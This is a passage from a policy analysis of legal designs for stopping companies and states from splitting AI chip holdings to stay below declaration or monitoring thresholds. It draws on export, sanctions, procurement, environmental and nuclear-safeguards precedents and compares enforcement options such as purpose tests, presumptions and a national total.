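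FinCEN already tries to encourage whistleblowers by offering them protection and the prospect of a reward, although it can't accept applications for rewards until it completes a rule. It evaluated 198 tips and referrals in fiscal 2025, far fewer than the 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, but one informed employee can explain the purpose of a series of deposits, which a bank would have to guess. For split chip holdings, the most useful informants would probably be accountants, purchasing staff and network engineers, because their work covers all the sites.

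## A ban on deliberate splitting for companies that hold chips

Suppose an accountant tells the authority that one person controls 20 companies, each with 16 H100s. Under an attribution rule based on control, she must declare all 320 chips, and the authority doesn't need to know why she divided them. If the law also made deliberate splitting an offence, the only difference in this case would be a heavier punishment.

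The offence would matter more where there are no holdings to add up. If a seller refuses an order that someone has placed through several companies, that person has tried to get around the rule, but nobody has received any chips. A director who lends her name to a company may never own a chip either. An attribution rule also has to define control, for example through votes, board appointments and contracts, and someone will eventually find a form of control that the definition omits. The offence can reach all of these people because it depends on what they were trying to do.

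### Evasion under export and sanctions law

US export law already has such an offence. BIS's *Part 764*, the enforcement part of the export regulations, forbids anyone to engage in a transaction or "take any other action with intent to evade" the rules, even if the action is otherwise lawful. It also forbids attempts, conspiracy, helping with a violation, and dealing in goods while knowing that someone has broken the export rules on them or is about to. For any of these, BIS can impose a civil penalty or bar the offender from exporting. Offenders can be imprisoned for up to 20 years, but only if prosecutors prove that they acted "willfully", the word whose meaning decided Ratzlaf's case.

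A firm also breaks the regulations if it fails to file a required report, and the paragraph that prohibits this doesn't mention intent. A chip law could likewise combine a strict duty to report with a ban on deliberate evasion.

EU sanctions law can hold people liable even if evasion wasn't their purpose. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 833/2014* (2024), which amends the rules on trade with Russia, forbids knowingly and intentionally taking part in activities whose object or effect is to circumvent the sanctions. The ban covers people who don't seek that result but know their participation may lead to it and accept that possibility. The law firm Skadden's *EU’s 14th Sanctions Package* (2024) describes the change as extending liability, while the Council presents it as a clarification that follows an earlier court ruling. Under similar wording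 for chips, a nominee director who suspected why someone wanted her signature, and signed anyway, would be liable even if she only wanted the fee.

In guidance on a separate EU regulation that freezes assets, the European Commission (2024) says that taking part in a structure created for circumvention can be a breach, even if no assets reach the sanctioned person. A chip authority with the same power could act once someone had set up the companies, before they bought any chips.

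The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1226*, which requires member states to treat sanctions violations as crimes, contains an aggregation rule. States may exempt most violations worth less than €10,000, but they must be able to add up linked violations of the same kind by the same offender. Three linked sales of €4,000 each by one trader therefore count as €12,000. If three traders make one sale each, the rule combines the sales only if prosecutors can show that one offender was behind all three.

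### Messages, purchase orders and guilty pleas

In March 2026 US authorities accused three men of conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) quotes messages from the court records. One of the men allegedly drafted a pitch to possible partners that mentioned buyers in China. Another told him to delete those lines because they would "draw attention from US government", and later added that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". If the messages are genuine, they show that the second man knew about the restrictions and wanted to keep the authorities from noticing, which a series of orders alone could only suggest.

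Companies probably leave more evidence of this kind than shopkeepers do. One of the alleged orders was for 750 servers at $170 million, and a purchase of that size would be hard to arrange without written messages. A company's compliance checks stopped that order, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Neither order produced any servers to count under an attribution rule, but prosecutors could still allege a conspiracy.

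Deliberate splitting would be harder to prove than an illegal export. Sending controlled chips to China without a licence is unlawful in itself, but keeping 16 chips in each of two rooms is not, so prosecutors would have to rely almost entirely on evidence of why the owner divided them. There would be little such evidence if the owner had arranged everything in conversation.

Participants who admit their own part may then be the best witnesses. In a case over servers made by the American company Super Micro, a broker has pleaded guilty while the company's co-founder denies the charges (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). The servers were worth $2.5 billion (Holloway 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in Nvidia chip smuggling case*). A guilty plea can also settle whether a defendant acted knowingly, without a trial. In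 October 2025, a Texas man and his company pleaded guilty in a case in which, according to court documents, he and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips (US Department of Justice, *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

### Four designs on the same facts

Suppose a law requires all owners of more than 100 H100-equivalents to declare their total, and requires monitoring at any site with more than 16. Two owners each have 320 H100s, divided equally among 20 sites.

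Marta controls 20 companies through nominees. None of them declares anything, because each seems to own only 16 chips. The other owner, a cloud company, keeps small servers near its customers to answer them faster. It openly owns all 20 sites and declares all 320 chips. Each site has two eight-chip servers and works independently of the others, so none needs monitoring.

| Design | What the authority must prove | Marta | Cloud company |
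| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of illegality | A purpose of avoiding the rules, and knowledge that this was a crime | Guilty if prosecutors can prove both | Not guilty |
| Purpose | A purpose of avoiding declaration or monitoring | Guilty if prosecutors can prove her reason | Not guilty |
| Rebuttable presumption | Common control and a suspicious pattern | Guilty unless she proves an innocent reason | Has to prove an innocent reason |
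| Liability without fault | Common control and a missing declaration, or a split that avoids monitoring | Liable | Liable only if the law bans the split itself |

A requirement to prove that the defendant knew splitting was illegal would be less of an obstacle with chips than with cash. Marta has spent $8 million, at $25,000 a chip, and has probably consulted a lawyer. Sellers could also print the rule on every invoice, which would make it hard for buyers to claim ignorance. The requirement would mostly protect the nominees she depends on, who signed some papers for a small fee and could more plausibly say they didn't know.

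A purpose test would spare the cloud company, which would have put its servers near customers even without a limit. But the offence should cover only companies that split their chips, not those that buy fewer to avoid monitoring. Suppose the cloud company wants 24 chips in a city but learns that monitoring starts above 16. If it buys only 16, it has deliberately avoided monitoring, but having fewer chips harms no one. If it buys all 24 and puts eight in the next street, it has split a holding. The US cash offence is broader, since it also covers someone who simply deposits less.

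Adopting the EU standard of awareness and acceptance would make it easier to convict the nominees. But if the standard applied to everyone, it might also catch the cloud company, whose managers know that 16-chip sites escape monitoring and accept that result. A court would probably rule that using an exemption isn't circumvention, but a chip law should make this explicit. The law could require that at least one person in the arrangement acted to avoid the rules, and extend liability to helpers who knew that someone might be doing so and accepted that possibility.

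A presumption like Australia's helps less against Marta than it seems to. The authority can't see a pattern across her companies until it has shown that she controls them, which is the hard part, and by then the attribution rule already makes her responsible for declaring 320 chips. The cloud company triggers the presumption immediately, because it openly owns 20 sites that are exactly at the limit. It can give good reasons for both the locations and the size of its sites. It can say that it chose the locations for speed, which the authority can check because a signal in optical fibre takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres and back, and that each site has 16 chips because two standard servers hold that many. A company of that size has the resources to explain itself, but a presumption that applies first to the more open of the two owners is a poor basis for a prison sentence.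 I would use it only for civil orders, such as temporary monitoring until the company has given its reasons.

Liability without fault works well for missing declarations. The authority can penalise Marta for declaring nothing, whatever her reason. If the cloud company forgets a site and declares 304 chips, it can pay a small penalty or correct the figure. But a strict ban on any layout that keeps sites below the monitoring limit would make the cloud company liable even though it had declared every chip.

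The best law would therefore combine strict civil liability for missing declarations with a crime of deliberate splitting. Its penalties would have to be large enough to deter companies that exist mainly on paper. Under the EU directive, a state can set the maximum fine at 5 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €40 million for most of the offences, and at 1 percent or €8 million for some failures to report. A nominee company with a turnover of €200,000 would face a maximum fine of €10,000 at the 5 percent rate, while its 16 chips cost about $400,000. A penalty based on the value of the chips would be better. According to Gerut, BIS announced a penalty of $252 million against Applied Materials in February 2026, twice the value of the $126 million of chip-making equipment involved. On the same basis, the nominee company would owe about $800,000.

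### Who should play the bank's part

Egan and Heim (2023) proposed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that US cloud providers take on a role like that of banks. At the time, the providers had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out computing power for AI.

Under the scheme, a provider would convert the chip-hours it already bills into a total number of operations for each customer. It would receive warnings when a customer reached, for example, 50 and 80 percent of a threshold set by the government. Before the customer crossed the threshold, the provider would have to check the customer's incorporation papers, directors and beneficial owners, or cut off access. A beneficial owner here means anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would also ask in general terms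 what the computing was for and report high-risk customers to the government.

Egan and Heim learned from banking that customers would split large projects among accounts and providers. A customer who divided a threshold-sized project equally among three providers would reach only a third of the threshold at each, too little for even the first warning. Egan and Heim therefore wanted providers to share information, though US competition law might restrict this. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the others, but it wouldn't match two nominees with different names who act for the same customer. To catch nominees, Egan and Heim suggested government investigations and spot checks, which seemed feasible because so few customers use that much computing.

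They also expected few customers to be near the threshold, since most would use far less or far more. That is plausible for a threshold aimed at the largest training runs, as theirs was, but a limit of 16 chips would be close to what universities and ordinary firms hold.

The US has since adopted only parts of this idea. The BIS rule on remote access takes account of a customer's ultimate parent, but only for certain foreign companies and large data centres. According to Fudan University, the draft export rule that the administration withdrew in March would probably have required sellers to confirm a small buyer's source of funds and check whether its ultimate owner had links to embargoed countries. The Chip Security Act, which has bills in both houses of Congress, would require controlled chips to have a way to verify their location. That would help an inspector find a chip but wouldn't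 identify its owner.

CBS News reported that US-based companies with Chinese owners obtained advanced chips, and that some leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns*, 2026). The US Commerce Department has since said that advanced-chip shipments to five countries would need licences, with an exception for businesses headquartered in the US (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*). If an exception like that depends only on where a company has its head office, a foreign owner could benefit from it through a US company.

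Egan and Heim's scheme covers customers who rent computing power. For companies that own chips, someone else has to do what banks do in financial reporting. Chip makers are few and know every serial number, but they sell much of their output to server manufacturers, so they may never deal with the final owner. Data-centre operators know who pays for the space and power, and they can count the chips years after the sale. But a company that keeps its chips in its own building has no outside operator.

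Distributors, including manufacturers that sell complete servers, are the best choice. They deal with the buyer, know who is paying, and can refuse an order before the buyer has any chips. Chipmakers could supply the serial numbers for a shared registry, and data-centre operators could confirm once a year which chips they house.

A distributor loses money when it refuses a sale, so its duty has to be enforceable. EU law offers two ways to enforce it. Under the 2024 directive, trading listed military or dual-use goods in breach of sanctions is a crime even if the seller was only seriously negligent. Under the Russia rules, a company that skipped simple checks can't defend itself by saying it didn't know.

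US export rules also lack an equivalent of the suspicious activity report. A person who learns of a violation must not deal in the goods concerned, but reporting it is optional (the person "may notify" BIS). A seller can therefore refuse a suspicious buyer without telling anyone, and the buyer can try elsewhere. In the case Gerut describes, the men allegedly tried again after the first refusal. A chip law should require sellers to report orders they refuse on suspicion of splitting.

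### Room for honest mistakes

A company that plans many small sites should be able to declare their locations and the reason for them in advance. If the declaration was true, the authority could not later treat the layout as deliberate splitting. The cloud company would need little more than a map and a page of explanation. Marta could file a declaration too, but she would have to name herself as the owner or lie, and the lie would be easier to prove than her purpose in splitting the chips. Companies would also have to keep the declaration up to date, as US exporters must with their statements to BIS, because sites that once worked separately might later work together.

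Companies also need time to correct errors. After a company first reports a significant violation, BIS gives it 180 days to submit a full account. It also lets companies combine minor violations in one submission each quarter. Disclosure counts in a company's favour and deliberately hiding a significant violation counts against it, but BIS decides how much weight to give either. The Justice Department can still prosecute.

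A chip law could be more generous and waive the penalty for an honest error corrected within 90 days, which is how often governments would update their registers under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. The waiver should end once an investigation begins, and BIS has a similar rule. Otherwise, an evader could wait for the inspectors to arrive and then correct the figures.

The government should not confiscate chips for a reporting fault alone. US export law makes any property seized under it subject to forfeiture, and in a Florida smuggling case the government is seeking to keep 50 H200s. That may be right for smuggled goods, but when a reporting offence was enough to justify seizure, the government took shops' lawful money. Even a temporary seizure would be expensive, because chips lose value as better ones appear. If 320 chips cost $8 million and lose 30 percent of their value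 in a year, an owner who gets them back after a year has lost $2.4 million and a year's use of them. The authority could instead inspect the chips where they are and forbid the owner to move or sell them. Forfeiture should require a court to find that the owner split the holding deliberately or obtained the chips unlawfully.

### If every chip were in a registry

One objection is that a complete registry would make the purpose offence redundant. If the registry listed every chip and its owner, the authority could total each owner's holdings automatically, and splitting them would achieve nothing. Anyone who gave the registry false information would already be committing an offence, so prosecutors would not need to prove why someone had 20 sites. They would also avoid some slow investigations. Gerut quotes a lawyer who says most export cases take years to develop.

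This is largely right about owners who use their own names, but a registry entry can be accurate and still hide who is in control. Each of Marta's companies owns 16 chips, so nobody has to lie unless the form asks who controls the company. If it does ask, and every buyer must answer before delivery, the offence of making a false statement would cover most of what her nominees do.

Some cases would remain. An organiser whose order falls through before anyone fills in a form has made no false statement. Old and smuggled chips may never enter the registry. And if small owners don't have to register, Marta's companies don't have to sign anything. The purpose offence therefore becomes more useful as the law exempts more holdings.

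A legislature should therefore pass both but fund the registry first. Without a record of who controls the companies, prosecutors would rarely learn of a split, let alone prove why someone made it.

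## Holding states to a rule against splitting

A prosecutor can charge a bank customer who splits deposits, but not a state that splits its chip holdings. A state writes its own reporting law, so it can set a per-site threshold and keep the chips in each building below it without breaking any domestic rule. It also has power over anyone who might report it, including the official who compiles the register.

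A draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It, closely related to the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, would have international inspectors oversee each state's search for its own chips. According to its notes, this may not be enough if a country deliberately undermines the search. A government could do so by exempting its defence ministry from the reporting law or by leaving the domestic inspectorate without staff. Still, states have accepted rules against splitting in other fields, and some have been held accountable for breaking them.

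### Government purchases divided to avoid a tender

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement under which governments open their larger contracts to foreign suppliers. Smaller contracts fall outside it, so a ministry that prefers a local firm has a reason to split a large order into small ones. The *Tokyo Round Government Procurement Code* of 1979 already forbade governments to divide purchases with the intent of getting below its threshold. The current version has been in force since April 2014, according to the WTO's *Revised Agreement on Government Procurement* (2012).

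The Agreement on Government Procurement forbids a public body to divide a purchase, or choose a way of valuing it, "with the intention of totally or partially excluding it" from the agreement (English text reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty record, Officiële Bekendmakingen, *Overeenkomst inzake overheidsopdrachten*). Like the US law against structuring cash transactions, the rule depends on the purpose of the split.

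Under the next paragraph of the agreement, if one requirement leads to several contracts for the same type of goods, the public body must value them together over 12 months, whatever its intention. Suppose a ministry needs computers worth €300,000 but buys €100,000 worth in each of March, June and September because its budget arrives in instalments. It must still compare €300,000 with the threshold, even though it was not trying to avoid the rules. The threshold for central government supplies in the EU is €140,000, according to Mondaq's *Public procurement thresholds for 2026-2027*. Governments have therefore accepted for themselves much the same pair of rules that the United States applies to cash.

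Renting doesn't avoid the threshold either. For a rental with no fixed end, the public body multiplies the monthly payment by 48, so servers rented for €3,000 a month count as €144,000.

A supplier that lost the chance to bid can complain. Each government must give suppliers at least ten days to bring a challenge and must have an independent authority to hear it. That authority may suspend the purchase. If it finds a breach, the supplier is entitled to corrective action or compensation, though a government may limit compensation to the cost of the tender or the challenge. Other governments can use the WTO's dispute procedure. If they win, they can retaliate only under the procurement agreement, so they cannot, for example, raise tariffs.

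Suppliers are good at policing procurement rules because they know the market and lose money when a contract never goes to open tender. But no supplier loses a sale when a government hides chips, and the one that sold the chips gained a customer. Complaints under a chip agreement would therefore have to come mainly from other governments.

Two features of the procurement agreement would be dangerous to copy. First, it covers only the public bodies that each government lists. However, a government that wants to remove a body from its list because it no longer controls that body must provide evidence, and other parties have 45 days to object. Second, when a government buys arms or anything indispensable for national defence, it can withhold information if it considers this necessary to protect its essential security interests. A chip agreement with that exception would be close to useless,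 since a defence ministry is an obvious place to hide chips. The procurement agreement also lacks a party that matters greatly for chips, since the Dutch record lists the United States, the EU and Japan as parties, but not China.

EU law goes further than WTO rules. *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) bars public bodies from subdividing a purchase "with the effect of preventing it from falling within the scope" of the directive, unless objective reasons justify it. The body has to give a reason that a court can check, so a supplier who complains doesn't have to prove why the body split the purchase. A wish to avoid a tender would not count as an objective reason.

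The directive has a weakness that a chip agreement should avoid. A public authority with several operational units must add up all their purchases, but a unit that is independently responsible for its own purchasing may count its purchases separately. If a chip agreement had the same exception, a government could give every university its own chip budget and count each university as a separate holder.

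Suppliers can enforce the directive in national courts, and the European Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice. In September 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation that would replace the directive (Europalov, *Forordning om offentlige anskaffelser (forslag 2026)*, 2026).

### Irish bogs below the threshold

In procurement, the public body itself does the splitting. *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), decided by the EU Court of Justice, also held a state responsible for a law that allowed private developers to split.

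A 1985 EU directive required states to assess projects likely to have significant environmental effects before approving them. For some types of project, states could set thresholds for when an assessment was needed. Ireland required one for peat extraction of 50 hectares or more, land reclamation of 100 hectares or more, and new forests of more than 70 hectares.

Under the forestry threshold's aggregation rule, a developer had to include any adjacent land planted by or for the same applicant in the previous three years. But the rule counted neighbours separately, so neighbours who each planted up to 70 hectares could together cover a whole conservation area without any assessment. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare, a survey found 59 new reclamation sites covering 256 hectares, or about 4.3 hectares each. Nobody had assessed any land clearance there, or any peat project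 anywhere in Ireland.

Ireland argued that the Commission had shown only a theoretical possibility of abuse. The Court replied that the wording of the Irish law was itself at fault, so the Commission didn't have to prove that anyone had misused the thresholds or wait for damage to occur. The Commission had pointed out that it was difficult to get evidence about projects below a threshold, and the same would be true of chip holdings below a threshold. The Court held that Ireland had broken EU law by setting thresholds without ensuring that developers couldn't defeat the directive by splitting projects. It did not consider whether the developers had coordinated or what they had intended.

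A chip agreement could use the same approach. If a state passed a law that let 100 companies hold 16 chips each without anyone counting them, other states could object to the law before anyone found a hidden chip. This is probably the most useful precedent for states, because a government that hides its chips still has to publish its laws.

The Commission lost on one point because it failed to show that intensive sheep farming, which it blamed for degrading 60,000 hectares, was a "project" under the directive. A test based on effects still needs a definition of what may not be split.

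The judgment came ten years after the Commission's first formal letter, and it only declared the breach and ordered Ireland to pay costs. In July 2003 the Commission went back to the Court and asked for a fine of €21,600 a day, according to Oireachtas (2005), the record of the Irish parliament. In 2005 Ireland adopted regulations that generally exempted only peat extraction below 10 hectares.

On 4 June 2026 the European Commission decided to take Ireland to the Court again, according to its *June infringements package* (2026). Ireland had halted peat cutting by its state-owned company and acted against private sites above 50 hectares, but significant unpermitted cutting continued despite the change in the law, especially on smaller sites. The remaining problem was therefore mostly on sites below the threshold Ireland had set in 1989.

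Commercial operators without the required permits exported 370,000 tonnes of peat a year, worth about €40 million, according to The Irish Times' *EU is taking Ireland to court over failure to stop illegal peat extraction* (2026). Such a total can show that a state isn't enforcing its rules even if nobody has a list of the extraction sites, and sales records could do the same for chips. But the dispute has lasted 37 years even though Ireland is an open country that accepts a court's binding rulings.

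### Whether a state's intention matters

A state can generally breach an international obligation without intending to. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the general rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. According to its commentary, a state breaches an obligation when its conduct falls short of what the obligation requires, and intention is relevant only if the obligation itself makes it so. The WTO's ban on splitting depends on intention because negotiators wrote the word into it. If the drafters of a chip agreement left the word out, nobody would have to prove what a state intended.

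Leaving intent out of the rule makes sense because a state's intent is often hard to identify. A minister may have ordered three sites to stay below a limit, while the engineers who built them were thinking about cooling. The accused state would also hold the evidence, and no foreign court can search a defence ministry.

Under the same articles, a state's conduct includes that of its ministries, armed forces and regional governments, and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. But owning a company isn't enough by itself to make the company's conduct the state's, so a state could place chips with firms it owns and deny that it had directed them. The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids this argument for training runs by requiring each state not to permit prohibited runs by anyone within its jurisdiction. Similar wording for chips would make a state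 answerable for every chip on its territory, whoever owned it.

### Material missing "for purposes unknown"

Nuclear safeguards show how this can work with a stock of dangerous material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear material in states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under its model agreement of 1972, inspectors aim to detect the diversion of significant quantities to weapons or "for purposes unknown", so they don't have to prove that a state is building a bomb. The agency's board can also report a state when inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has taken place.

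The model agreement lets a state exempt small amounts from safeguards, but the limit applies to everything exempt in the whole state at one time. For plutonium and enriched uranium, it is normally 1 kilogram in total. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 20 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by its enrichment. If a state has 600 grams of plutonium in one city and 500 grams of 90 percent enriched uranium in another, its total is

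600 + 0.9 × 500 = 1,050 grams

and it can't exempt both. The US rule on radioactive sources would treat two locked rooms in one hospital separately, but under the IAEA's rule even putting the material in different cities doesn't help.

A chip agreement could copy this limit. With a national allowance of 1,000 H100-equivalents, a state could exempt 62 sites with 16 each and would have to declare the rest. The IAEA exempts material only when the state asks. If chip exemptions worked the same way, inspectors would also learn from the requests that the small sites exist.

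### What the draft agreement presumes

Under Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues, states may not develop or "seek to" develop artificial superintelligence. Proving what a state seeks would be difficult, so Article II creates a presumption. AI development "shall be assumed" to have that aim if it both lacks explicit authorisation from the agreement's technical body and violates the limits on training. The article doesn't give the state a way to rebut the presumption.

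The presumption applies to development, not possession. A state with 10,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse would break other parts of the agreement, but it would trigger Article II only if inspectors could show what the state had trained on them, which is much harder than finding the chips.

A ban on deliberate splitting would be harder to enforce than the other possible rules for a chip agreement. Another state could seldom prove that a split was deliberate without a defector's testimony or an intercepted message, and revealing that evidence could expose its source.

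An effect test removes that problem, but the exception for objective reasons would cause repeated disputes. Governments have legitimate reasons to keep computers in hospitals, weather stations and army bases. In EU procurement, a judge decides whether a reason is good enough. The United States and China would have to judge each other's reasons themselves, and they would probably fail to agree in the cases that mattered.

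A presumption is more promising if it depends on something inspectors can see, such as unregistered chips. The state could rebut it by giving inspectors access to the machines, their records and the staff who ran them. This would inconvenience an innocent university, but an innocent military base might refuse access in order to protect unrelated secrets. Inspectors would therefore need a way to check the chips without seeing everything else in the building.

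### One total for the whole state

A simpler solution is to remove the threshold that makes splitting worthwhile. Each state would declare one national total that included every AI chip at every site on its territory. If *c* is the number of H100-equivalents at a site, the total is

*T* = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + …

A state that must declare the total number of chips in its territory reports 1,500 H100s whether they are all in one building or split among 100 buildings with 15 in each. Ownership also matters much less. Each chip is in only one place at a time, so subsidiaries, joint ventures and chains of 51 percent shares don't change the total.

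As with companies, a site can be declared without being monitored, so the agreement could require only the location and number of chips for sites with up to 16. It could also exempt weak types of chip, such as those in ordinary gaming computers, so that households wouldn't have to be covered. That would be safer than exempting small sites, because dividing a holding of powerful chips wouldn't make any of them exempt. An evader could still buy large numbers of weak chips, so the agreement would need a way to revise the list of exempt types.

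Drafters would have to decide which territories declare their own total. Taiwan, which China claims, makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan isn't a party to the non-proliferation treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the United States. The WTO's procurement agreement avoids the question of statehood by admitting separate customs territories, and Taiwan joined on that basis in 2009.

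Chips that a government owns or rents abroad would count in the host country's total. This works only if the host has joined the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues would deny AI chips to states that haven't joined, which would help with new chips but not with those already in these states.

With a national total, legal splitting disappears. The remaining problem is that a government may leave some chips out. Inspectors can check the declared sites by visiting a random sample. If 5 percent of them have more chips than the state declared, the chance that 60 visits reveal at least one is

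1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 percent

Inspectors cannot find an undeclared site by sampling declared ones, however many visits they make.

The agreement also needs some tolerance for mistakes, because a state with 500,000 chips will never count them perfectly. A tolerance of 0.1 percent of the total would be risky, since a government could use those 500 chips to equip 41 secret sites with 12 chips each. A better rule would allow small errors in the count at declared sites but no undeclared sites. A government that discovered an undeclared site itself could have a fixed time to declare it.

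### Finding what a government left out

Any AI chips outside the register are a breach, so the declaration makes a hidden site easier to recognise once someone finds it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden sites as a separate task from checking declared ones. States would have to verify that nobody had concealed data centres or large, dispersed collections of chips. Devices built into or attached to chips can show what known chips are doing, but to find unknown chips the authorities would depend mainly on people.

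Baker and colleagues consider three ways to get information from people. Whistleblower programmes are fairly simple and could start soon, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Interviews with staff can reveal inconsistencies, unless the staff lie well. National intelligence agencies can collect information without the monitored state's consent, but third countries find it hard to verify what an agency tells them.

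They conclude that states could eventually become confident about compliance, but they limit this conclusion to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. It therefore provides little assurance about a cache of 12 chips. Even much larger caches are hard to detect from outside, and perhaps only two or three people need to know about one this small.

Challenge inspections can turn a suspicion into evidence that other countries will accept. An intelligence agency may know of a suspicious building from an informant it can't name. If inspectors then find chips there, the agency doesn't have to reveal how it knew. Inspectors have to arrive quickly, because twelve H100s fit in two servers and a van could take them away in an afternoon.

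Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they appear to reverse its voting rule. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. In their draft, an inspection needs approval from an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China and makes all "proactive" decisions by consensus. If approving an inspection counts as proactive, either country could block an inspection of itself. The convention's rule would be much better, because these are the two countries whose compliance matters most.

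The convention allows challenge inspections, but no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Governments may fear that they will be embarrassed if an inspection finds nothing, or that the other side will request an inspection in return.

A state may also turn the inspectors away. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself and also as grounds for presuming that the state has something to hide, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. This presumption is fairer than inferring guilt from the number or size of a state's sites, because the state can avoid it by letting the inspectors in.

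### Three sites with 12 chips each

Suppose a state has declared 200,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors then find three undeclared sites with 12 each. One ministry paid for all 36 chips, and nothing shows that the sites have worked together. The ministry says it bought the chips for three separate research groups.

| Rule | What the inspectors must show | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per-site limit of 16 | More than 16 at one site, or sites that work together | No breach |
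| Ban on splitting on purpose, as in the WTO agreement | The ministry divided the chips to avoid the limit | No breach without evidence of purpose |
| Ban on splitting by effect, as in the EU directive | One holding of 36 divided into parts below the limit | Breach unless the research groups are an objective reason |
| Presumption in Article II of the draft | Unauthorised development that violates the training limits | Not triggered by the chips alone |
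| National allowance of 1,000 exempt chips | The state never asked to exempt these | Breach, although it could have exempted them |
| National total | The chips are missing from the register | Breach |
| National total with a presumption | The chips are missing from the register | Breach, and the state must show that they did no forbidden work |

Under the per-site limit, the result would change if inspectors found that the three sites had run a job together, because the draft would then treat them as one covered cluster of 36. Under the ban by effect, the result could change if three universities had bought the chips with their own money, since there might be no single holding to divide. Under the national total, the result would be the same in either case.

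Inspectors would still want to know what the chips had been doing. If 16 H100s need about a week to reach the level of training that requires approval, 12 need just under ten days, so a single site could already have broken the training rules. This might not trigger the presumption in Article II, because "limits" could mean only the level at which the draft bans training, which one site would need about two years and eight months to reach.

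The 36 chips are only 0.018 percent of what the state declared, and on their own they hardly matter. They matter more for what they suggest about other sites. If inspectors find a share *d* of all hidden sites and have found *k*, a rough estimate of the number that exist is

*k* / *d*

Three finds suggest about 30 sites and 360 chips if *d* is 10 percent, or about 300 sites and 3,600 chips if *d* is 1 percent. Nobody would know *d* with any confidence, and three finds are too few for a precise estimate, but the calculation shows why inspectors shouldn't dismiss a small cache as a clerical error.

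The draft by Scher and colleagues provides for a dispute process to avoid unnecessary "Protective Actions", and the notes to the related treaty mention destroying chips if a state persists in its violations. Threatening such destruction over 36 chips would be reckless. A sensible first response would be to register the chips, move them to a monitored facility and ask for the ministry's purchase records. Inspectors could then visit other places the ministry had sent equipment. If the government had found the sites itself and reported them, other states should treat it more leniently. The draft already requires a state that discovers a prohibited training run to report and stop it.

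The head of the draft's technical body could also lower the limit of 16 immediately if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either the United States or China could veto it. A limit of eight would cover any site with 12 chips, but the next evader could build sites with eight. A national total avoids this problem because it has no per-site limit to stay under.
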